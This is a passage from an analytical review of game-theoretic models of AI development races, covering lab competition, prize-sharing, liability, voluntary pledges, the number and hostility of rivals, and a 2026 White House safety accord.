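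In another evolutionary model, from *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), each player starts with an endowment. If too few players contribute to a common goal, all of them may lose what remains of their endowments, so a careful player has something at stake besides its winnings. This is closer to a disaster that would destroy a company's existing business or a country's cities.

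In the long race the safe rival has income to lose, and sharing the loss makes unsafe behaviour more common. If γ is 1 and nobody monitors the developers, copiers prevail over always-unsafe developers only when q is above 50%, compared with 25% when the loss is not shared. Imitation depends on relative success, so a disaster that also hurts careful developers makes their behaviour look less successful. The catastrophe cancels out of the preemption game for a similar reason.

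A larger loss changes the short race as well. Suppose that a disaster destroys the unsafe developer's winnings, as before, and also costs C times the whole prize. This extra loss may fall on the unsafe developer alone or on both developers. Suppose also that two unsafe developers are no more likely to cause a disaster than one. Using the paper's method and v = 1.5, the boundaries become:

| Extra loss (C) | All-safe pays better if q is above | Safety spreads if q is above (loss is private) | Safety spreads if q is above (loss is shared) |
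|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 11% | 33% | 47% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 5.4% | 10% |

A large loss almost eliminates the innovation zone. If each developer loses ten times the prize in a disaster (C = 10), speed is collectively better only when the chance of disaster is below 1.6%. Careful behaviour also spreads at much lower probabilities of disaster than in the original model, which is consistent with the view that a large shared danger favours restraint. But careful behaviour spreads less easily when the loss is shared than when it is private, so the dilemma zone is wider. At C = 10, this zone runs from 1.6% to 10% for a shared loss and from 1.6% to 5.4% for a private one.

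### Whose welfare the model measures

*To regulate or not* measures social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which excludes customers, workers and bystanders. This omission can bias the result in either direction, because the model leaves out both the benefits these people would get from the early arrival of a new medicine or a cheaper service and any harm they would suffer.

In the long race, this measure can depart far from the ordinary meaning of welfare. If four developers share the market of 4 and precautions cost each of them 1, each earns nothing when all are safe. When all are unsafe, each earns something unless the setback is certain, so by this measure unsafe development is better even at a setback probability of 99%. The result may describe a real problem, that an industry with thin profits cannot afford safety, but it does not show that society would be better off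 without the precautions.

Averaging players' payoffs is less of a problem when only the players are affected, as in the two standard cooperation games that *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) studies. An AI race, however, affects far more people than the developers running it.

Han and others have since modelled some of the missing parties. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users who adopt an AI system gain less if its developer ignores the rules, and can end up worse off than if they had not used it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can scrutinise developers or regulators. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide how closely to monitor AI systems, and companies can shift growing risks onto them unless incentives prevent it. These models have no race for a prize, so they do not show whether the innovation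 zone would still exist if users were taken into account. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* itself lists the neglect of social context among the gaps in existing models.

### Incentives when nobody knows the risk

A regulator would need to know q and v to tell whether a race is in the dilemma zone. Both are hard to estimate until people use a technology widely, and by then it may be too late to change it. Han's group therefore looked for incentives that would work without this knowledge.

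Careful developers can punish unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a punisher slows both its rival and itself. If each punishment reduces both speeds by 1.125, the punisher stops making progress and the unsafe rival slows to a quarter of its former speed. The rival still wins, but it needs about 264 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less per round. Punishers then prevail over unsafe developers when q is above 56%, instead of 78%. Punishment strong enough to stop both developers removes the dilemma zone.

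Careful developers can also reward one another with staff or knowledge. This helps only if the reward speeds up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. If it adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers who give rewards prevail over unsafe ones when q is above 44%. Developers who accept rewards without giving any do better than those who give them, so rewarding stays rare. Unsafe developers can then return, and the population cycles among the three behaviours.

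Effective punishment that requires few resources also suppresses unsafe behaviour in the innovation zone, where the group considers that behaviour beneficial, whereas rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. The recommendation depends on the size of the private setback. If every developer would lose ten times the prize in a disaster, punishment can be excessive only when q is below 1.6%, so a regulator unsure of the risk has much less reason to avoid punishment.

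Voluntary pledges come closer to solving the problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who may promise each other to be safe. The promise binds only if both make it, and the other developer or an outside institution slows down anyone who breaks it. A developer that never promised is not punished for taking risks.

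Developers who openly take risks prevail when q is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge and punish cheats, but to skip precautions when racing anyone who refuses to pledge. At higher values of q, developers act safely without pledging. If punishment is weak, some developers pledge and then cheat.

Pledging works because pledgers refuse to be careful alone. When a pledger meets someone who will not pledge, both are unsafe and each earns P, so the non-pledger cannot outrun the pledger. Two pledgers each earn R. Apart from the small cost of making the promise, pledgers therefore prevail over open risk-takers whenever R is larger than P. This is exactly when all-safe yields more than all-unsafe, and nobody has to know where that boundary lies for pledging to work.

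This reasoning also holds if the developers share the loss from a disaster, because a larger loss lowers P and leaves R unchanged. The reasoning requires each developer to see whether its rival has pledged and whether it keeps the pledge. Developers also pledge only for their own benefit, so they would have no reason to promise protection against harm that falls only on other people.

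## How the number of rivals and the size of the prize change safety

Adding competitors makes a race more dangerous in most of the cases Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out, and it widens the dilemma zone in the evolutionary models. Two forces can produce this result. The first is the contest for the prize, in which going faster improves a competitor's chance of winning at its rivals' expense. The second is the hazard externality, in which each competitor's haste endangers all of them but each counts only its own loss.

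Competitors hurry because they want to win the prize and because they ignore the losses they might cause others. A remedy for one of these causes may leave the other in place. If the winner has to share the prize, competitors gain less by hurrying, but each still ignores the harm it might do to the rest. If competitors must pay for that harm, they take it into account but still want to finish first. Gan's model of three AI labs separates the two causes and shows how much of the labs' haste each explains.

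### A model of three racing labs

The three labs have equal computing power, which doubles every six months whatever they do. Each starts with a system that can automate machine learning engineering and finishes with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, which is the fraction of its computing power it puts into making its systems more capable. It gives another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

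A lab must quadruple its computing power to double the pace of its capability research. Better systems also help with the research, so by the end of the period the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S. The danger at any moment is

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

State hazard comes from using a powerful system, and step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger one. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger of every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore makes each later stage safer, but it also exposes the labs to each dangerous system for longer. In Gan's baseline, the gain in knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under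 a joint agreement would slow down.

A catastrophe at any one of the three labs ruins them all. Otherwise, each lab keeps its own business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% when all three are tied.

When the labs race, each puts half of its computing power into research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. That share is 0.06%, and under it the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 5.8%. Such a small share is enough only because computing power keeps growing. By the end, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than three times the amount it would have put into research at the start of the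 race. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe 47%.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of real risks. The 75% and the 18 months both come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Because Gan fitted the contest to a research share of 50%, the model takes a fast race as given and shows what could make labs choose it. It doesn't predict how fast labs will race.

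### How much each force explains

Gan describes each lab's choice with a hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. A lab with a hurdle of 1% accepts another month only if the delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1% of its current value.

Under a common rule, some lab wins the prize however fast the labs move, so a month's delay costs them only the time value of money, which sets the hurdle at 0.25%.

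A lab that decides alone also loses 0.25% by finishing a month later. But the delay protects three equal stakes and the lab counts only its own, so without a contest it will delay only if that reduces the danger by at least 0.75%, three times its loss.

With a contest, a month's delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5% of its expected payoff. The total private cost is 2.75%, and three times that is 8.25%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. In general,

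hurdle = N × [r + κπ(N − 1)/N],

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ a measure of how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds (7.5% here), and π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (one half).

Gan then removes each force from the model in turn.

| Forces at work | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
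| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction from removing both the contest and the externality. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

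The order matters because the hurdle formula multiplies the two forces. Tripling a private cost of 0.25% barely changes a lab's behaviour, while tripling one of 2.75% changes it a great deal. Most of the danger comes from the two forces combined, and it is credited to whichever one Gan removes first. The average is only a convention for dividing that credit.

The division between the contest and the externality also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, and removing it second closes 20%. The contest's average share is 44%, so the externality now accounts for more than half of the gap. People who disagree about the size of the risk should therefore also disagree about whether the prize is the main problem.

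### Where the calibration fails

When the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a research share of 50% an equilibrium. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month of exposure is worse and delay is less useful. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as possible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period, which Gan cites, run from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration does not work for part of the forecast range.

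The calibration also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the cost of waiting and the externality are enough to push labs past 50% without any contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe is 5% to 10%. Those estimates cover both slow and fast development, and Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

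The direction of the results is more robust than the fit. If Gan shortens the takeoff period to nine months and keeps the contest at its baseline strength, the labs race at the maximum research share of 95%, with a 77% risk. Removing the contest first still closes 91% of the gap. But a contest is bound to look important in a model that assumes a fast race and a high risk, because the labs lose so little by waiting that only a prize could make them hurry.

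### More labs

Each additional lab makes safety harder to maintain in two ways. A lab then bears a smaller share of the total harm from a disaster, so it ignores more of the harm it might cause. It also has one more rival to take the prize from.

| Labs | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
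| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, a fifth lab adds no danger because four are already racing as fast as they can. Because the model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, they put 95% of their computing power into research and serve no customers, which no real company would do. This omission probably exaggerates how much a fourth lab speeds up the race.

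The table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each of five labs contributes a fifth of it. This isolates the effect of incentives, but a new lab with its own powerful systems would probably add some danger. Gan also tries a version in which every lab contributes a fixed amount. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It falls after three because each lab's chance of the prize shrinks relative to the business it would lose in a catastrophe. Individual labs may therefore become more careful as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five because more labs contribute to it.

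In both Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, as a newcomer with its own data centres would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, which is closer to breaking up an existing company or, in reverse, merging two. Because the two models make opposite assumptions about resources, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the added danger comes from the rivalry itself.

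The models differ more on what to do about resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above a critical size, beyond which firms race for a technology with negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers spend some of them on safety. Restricting access to computing power can therefore make development less safe in a small market. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the paper, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study related tools, the price of computing power and subsidies for safety, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

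### When more rivals do not raise the risk

Competition can improve safety when each company bears the cost of its own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one supplier's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. An accident damages the reputation of the firm that caused it or brings a penalty, and either works like a higher cost of production. A firm can therefore take customers from rivals by investing in safety. Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

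Competition for customers pushes Tsoy's firms towards safety, whereas competition for a prize pushes Gan's labs towards speed. This is because a careless travel agency can lose its customers the next month, while a lab that finishes first by taking a shared risk keeps the prize if nothing goes wrong. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the model, and finds that even for ordinary accidents the supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of that investment.

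In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed can improve the overall outcome and make private competitors more cautious. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, extra teams can also lower the risk slightly when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

### Smaller prizes

The size of the prize (π) and the value of a head start (κ) appear in the formula for the hurdle only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. If the winner in Gan's baseline had to divide half of its prize equally among the three labs, π would fall from one half to one quarter, the research share from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Sharing the whole prize would remove the contest and leave a 12% risk. Reducing the value of a head start, for example by making it easier for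 customers to switch to a later system, would work as well as sharing. If the prize made up three quarters of everything at stake, the labs would race at the maximum speed and the risk would be 81%.

Bova and colleagues give companies a way to share the prize voluntarily. Under the windfall clause that they study, each company promises to donate a fraction τ of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. They add this promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and introduce donation enmity, d, which measures how bad it is for a company that the money goes to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause works as if the companies' enmity had fallen from e to

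e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

For two companies with an enmity of 1, µ = 1 and publicly known capabilities, the paper's formulas give these results.

| Share pledged (τ) | Risk if d is 0.2 | Each company's expected payoff | Risk if d is 0.6 | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 | 67% | 0.17 |
| Half | 45% | 0.36 | 54% | 0.21 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.40 |

The companies do best here by promising to give everything away, because without that promise they would probably lose it in a disaster. A full pledge is better than none as long as donation enmity is below 0.83. If the companies' enmity towards each other were 0.5, the race would be less dangerous even without a pledge, and the limit would fall to 0.56. Bova and colleagues likewise find that companies have most reason to join when competition is most dangerous.

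Companies that sign a clause before they know who is ahead can still want it once they find out. Suppose one company turns out to lead by 0.6, with an enmity of 1 and a donation enmity of 0.2. Without a clause, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0. A pledge of 45% is enough to make the leader completely safe, and it raises their expected payoffs to 0.91 and 0.36. The exception is a leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity. It can already win with complete precautions, so it has no use for a clause, but its race is not dangerous either.

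To persuade companies to join, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A company then risks nothing by signing first, because it owes nothing if a rival stays out. But this also lets a single company block the agreement. Without that condition, each company would have a reason to stay out and let the others make the sacrifice.

The result depends on how much the companies value the causes they would donate to. A donation enmity of 0.2 means that they consider giving the money away 80% as good as keeping it, which is an optimistic assumption about shareholders. The model also requires a prize that the winner can divide, such as profit but not military superiority. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise to donate.

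### Making the deployer pay

In the preemption game, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers two remedies.

With private liability, the player that causes a catastrophe pays for it. The paper puts the required amount at twice each player's loss, which is the total harm when there are two players. In the earlier example, deployment cost 1, had an 80% chance of success, and risked a loss of 10 for each state. Going first was better once the prize exceeded 1.25, although deployment had a positive value only above 3.75. If the deployer instead bears the whole loss of 20 and its rival is fully compensated, going first is better only when the prize exceeds 6.25. At that prize, deployment breaks even for the two states together.

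Prize-sharing can produce the same threshold without liability. If the state that deploys second receives a fraction S of the prize, the fraction that closes the gap in this example is

S = (1 − p)C / (k + 2(1 − p)C),

where p is the probability of success, C each state's loss in a catastrophe and k the cost of deployment. With the figures above, S is 40%. It is 14% if C is 1 and 49% if C is 100. The worse the catastrophe, the more evenly the states must split the prize, though the loser's share never needs to reach half.

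The paper argues that even if a court can do little after a catastrophe, liability makes developers more careful beforehand. Small accidents and total ones have the same technical cause, so a developer that fears paying for a small accident will also reduce the chance of a total one. This argument is reasonable for companies that have assets and answer to a government. It is much weaker for the two rival states in the example, because no authority could force the deploying state to pay.

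The paper also warns that a monitoring agreement can slow a race during development but become unstable near the end, when a state close to finishing may break it and rush. Prize-sharing helps at that point because it reduces what a state gains by breaking the agreement. But it works only if states believe the winner will share, and the winner of a race for dominance would be the party best able to refuse.

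### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that having every lab publish its capability findings immediately removes both the contest and the externality without a speed limit. The labs then all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does. A lab that speeds up also advances everyone else's systems, so it faces all the danger its research adds. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, and no longer depends on the number of labs.

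This result contradicts the usual worry that openness speeds up a race, but it requires a degree of openness that no real company practises. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, which restores part of the contest, and a lab that keeps some research private still has the usual reasons to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals outside the arrangement, who would see the published findings too. Transparency about safety, such as showing how much computing power goes to safety research, does not weaken the contest because each lab's capability findings stay private.

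### Restraint by one lab

In the cases from Gan's model given earlier, when one lab restrains itself, risk falls only 27% to 30% as much as it would if the same limit bound all three labs.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When one lab holds back a little, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes them more careful, but a month's head start may also change their odds of winning by more, which makes them hurry. With N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's own business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three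 times each lab's business for rivals to slow down, and with four, more than eight times.

In all of these models, a commitment must be credible. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to adopt the common share would collapse, because each would gain by speeding up again. In the evolutionary models, pledges hold because pledgers refuse to be careful alone and can punish cheats. Labs in Gan's model can do neither, since each chooses one speed for the whole race.

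### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, have an internal team check that these controls work, appoint an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, although it states that writing the steps into law may make sense later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

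The accord could still reduce the danger if its audits made labs spend more on safety. Gan raises every lab's safety share to see how much the danger would fall.

| Safety share | Research share of racing labs | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4.1% |

Each increase in safety knowledge makes the race safer, but the labs offset part of the gain by speeding up, because they have less danger to avoid by going slowly. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. With a 25% improvement, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The model omits customer revenue, and at a safety share of 25% its labs serve no customers at all. Real labs do serve customers, so they would have less room to speed up.

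Gan's calculation is better evidence about the absence of a speed limit than about the audits. The model does not include what an auditor would find or how a board would respond to a bad audit. If a board delayed a release after a bad audit, the race would slow, which the model assumes cannot happen. But the accord does not require the companies to publish audit results, so a rival could not easily tell whether such a delay had happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

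Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December company leaders and the heads of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December.

### Do limits on rivals protect incumbents?

If fewer competitors make a race safer, governments could restrict entry, allow mergers or set requirements that only large companies can afford. These measures would also benefit the companies already in the lead. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs had complained about being left out of the rule-making. The same week, the US government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss regulating advanced models.

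In these models, the incumbents' interests can coincide with the public's. In Gan's baseline, a common rule more than triples the three labs' expected payoff, mainly because they are far more likely to survive to collect it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that companies may ask for regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company's potential profit from a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

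But neither model supports restricting entry over limiting speed. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6% and excludes nobody. Merging the labs into one would also lower it to 6%, because a single lab has no rival to beat and bears all the danger it creates. A merger would also put the technology under the control of a few people, which Katzke and Futerman consider a serious danger in itself. Gan's model includes only the labs' own payoffs, so it cannot show whether the lower risk is worth higher prices, slower access to better systems or concentrated power.

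A speed limit can favour incumbents too, depending on how regulators write it. The labs in Gan's model have equal computing power, so devoting the same share of it to research gives them the same speed. If one lab had four times as much, an equal share would let it advance twice as fast as the others, and the rule would preserve its lead. A limit on the rate of progress would avoid this, but regulators would have to measure capability, which is harder than counting chips.

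Competition law complicates any such agreement. US guidance calls for weighing the benefits of research joint ventures and standard setting against their harm to competition. Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but says the model does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Lawyers have already raised antitrust concerns about the accord because its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, even though they have agreed nothing about speed.

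## How hostility and the gap between leader and laggard change safety

Evenly matched rivals seem to have the strongest reason to cut corners, because a small gain in speed can decide the race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none in an exact tie. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly equal. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard has a real chance of winning. A tie is more dangerous when they are only moderately hostile or the laggard's technology works poorly.

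### Deploying now or learning more

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. At the end of every period, each state has the same fixed chance of rising one level, so a laggard can catch up by luck.

In each period a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. A state at level 1 has only a weak version. A state at level 2 can deploy the weak version, which it now understands better, or a stronger one that it barely understands. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger.

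A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster or have no effect, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the stronger version acts first, or a coin toss decides the order if they are equally strong. The second version matters only if the first has no effect. Each state loses 1 in a disaster, e (the enmity) if its rival wins safely, and nothing if it wins.

Stafford and colleagues compare ties with gaps by giving each state a 1% chance per period of rising a level and varying how well the weak version works. If the weak version has some effect 14% of the time, the probabilities are as follows.

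| State's knowledge | Version deployed | Victory | Disaster | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Weak | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Level 2 | Weak | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Level 2 | Strong | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The same weak version is eleven times as likely to cause a disaster when a state at level 1 deploys it. A laggard that catches up can therefore compete just as effectively at much less risk.

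### When the laggard gambles

Suppose both states are at level 2. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning and an expected loss of e/2. Deploying the weak version has a 14% chance of ending the race at once, which reduces a state's expected loss by 0.14 × e/2, and a 1% chance of a disaster, which increases it by 0.01. Deploying is better when e is above about 0.14. Below that value, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.

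When a laggard at level 1 deploys, the race also has a 14% chance of ending, but that includes an 11% chance of disaster. The laggard therefore deploys only if 14% of its expected loss from waiting is more than 0.11. When e is 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.52, and 14% of that is 0.07, so it waits. When e is 0.9, the expected loss is about 0.88, and 14% of that is 0.12, so it deploys.

| Enmity (e) | Probability that the race ends in disaster, from a tie at level 2 | The same, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1 |
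|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 41% |

The laggard starts to gamble when enmity reaches about 0.79. If the weak version had an effect only 12% of the time, enmity would have to reach 0.94, and a laggard with even worse technology never gambles. Stafford and colleagues prove a more general result, which holds when disasters are rare for a state that understands what it deploys and fairly likely for one that does not. The outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weak version has any effect. If this product is very small, there is no danger. In a middle range a tie is riskier than a gap, and above that range a gap is riskier.

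In this example, a gap adds far more danger at high enmity than it removes at moderate enmity, partly because the states learn so slowly that even a leader deploys the weak version instead of waiting to master the technology. When learning is faster, a lead can improve safety much more, as the next example shows.

Higher enmity never lowers the risk in the model. It does not change the chance that a given deployment goes wrong, so it raises the risk only when it pushes a state into a riskier choice. In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to take great risks to match a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. A leader facing a hostile laggard may also deploy sooner than it otherwise would, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

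### How a safer technology can raise the risk

People who feel safer often take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. In Gan's model of AI labs, faster work offsets part of the benefit of extra safety research. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, states can offset more than all of the benefit.

In the paper's example, each state has a 25% chance per period of rising a level. The weak version of the technology has an effect half the time, and the strong version 95% of the time. A level 2 state that deploys the weak version causes a disaster 5% of the time. The paper varies the full deployment risk, which is the chance of disaster when a state below level 3 deploys the strongest version it has. The table gives the overall risk for a race that starts with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1.

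| Full deployment risk | Overall risk if e is 0.3 | Overall risk if e is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

When e is 0.3 and the full deployment risk is below about 17%, both states always deploy their strongest version. Above 17%, the laggard can decide that its strongest version is too dangerous and wait, while the leader uses the weak version. Above about 20%, the leader can also wait, because it expects both states to use only the weak version if the laggard catches up. The overall risk therefore falls as the strongest version becomes more dangerous.

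An improvement that cuts the full deployment risk from 18% to 16% nearly doubles the overall risk, from 9% to 17%. The full deployment risk would have to fall below about 9% to make the race as safe as it was at 18%. At this level of hostility, when the full deployment risk is 25%, the overall risk is 9% if the two states are tied and 4% if one is ahead.

When hostility, e, is 0.6, the states deploy their strongest versions as long as the risk from full deployment is below about 30%. Cutting that risk from 25% to 18% lowers the overall risk from 27% to 19%. When e is 0.3, the same cut raises the overall risk from 4% to 9%. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they are already deploying the most dangerous versions.

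Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold safety findings until they can make a powerful weapon much safer, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states prefer it. The second suggestion can also backfire. If e is 0.3 and the full deployment risk is 25%, cutting the weak version's disaster risk from 5% to 4% raises the overall risk from 3.7% to 6.5%, because the leader now deploys the weak version instead of waiting. The weak version's risk has to fall to about 2% before the overall risk drops below its original level, to 3.2%.

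The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lets users explore the same question. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough and that its deployment also needs strategic thought.

These figures describe a favourable case, because the model often has several equilibria and the paper analyses the one with the lowest risk. For instance, when e is 0.3 and the full deployment risk is 25%, two tied states may both use the weak version, with an overall risk of 9%, or both use the strong one, with a risk of 26%, and in either case neither would gain by changing its own choice. When one state starts ahead, the overall risk is 4% if the states expect caution in a tie and 10% if they expect recklessness. Stafford and colleagues report that the safest and most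 dangerous equilibria differ most when each state will hold back only if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.

### Why other models find a close race more dangerous

The results disagree mainly because Stafford and colleagues assume that a state that is behind can deploy its inferior technology, which may win the race or cause a disaster. If the laggard in the first example could not deploy anything until it caught up, the overall risk at an enmity of 0.9 would fall from 41% to 6.7%, and the gap would no longer be more dangerous than the tie.

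In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with public capabilities, the laggard affects safety only by threatening to overtake the leader, and that threat is strongest when their capabilities are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow a weaker state to win by luck, but in their basic model only the winner deploys the technology. They find that states cut safety drastically if they learn their capabilities are close, and compete less if they learn they are far apart.

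In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. In their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the laggard races at full speed even in the equilibrium where firms pace, which adds no danger and lets both firms pace together sooner. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the same behaviour by a hostile laggard might be the most dangerous part of the race.

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, waiting is also more attractive to tied states, because each has an even chance of mastering the technology first and can hope to win safely. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states make only one decision and cannot learn more before deploying.

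Which assumption is better depends on the technology. A biological weapons programme can release a pathogen whether it is ahead or behind, and anthrax did escape from the Soviet programme at Sverdlovsk. A laggard in AI is dangerous in the same way only if a less advanced system could both cause a shared disaster and give its owner a chance of winning. If only the most advanced system could do either, the models that focus on the danger of ties fit better. Fernández Domingos and Han found some evidence that laggards take risks, since people who fell behind in their experimental race tended to choose unsafe development.

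Stafford and colleagues also call how the race ends a crucial assumption. In their model, either state can win in any period, even from behind. If a race instead ended when one side got so far ahead that the other gave up, they expect that corner-cutting would be greatest near that point, but they have not modelled such a race.

The results are similar when the disaster harms only the state that causes it, when even level 3 is not completely safe, and when more than two states compete. With three states, a single leader is safest when enmity is low or the weak version works poorly, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the weak version works well. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

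Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding directly from this result that other countries should help a laggard catch up, or help a leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity may work better. Helping a very weak laggard could make it just capable enough to gamble. An outsider would also have to know how hostile the rivals were and how well the laggard's technology worked, and a mistake about either could make the intervention harmful.

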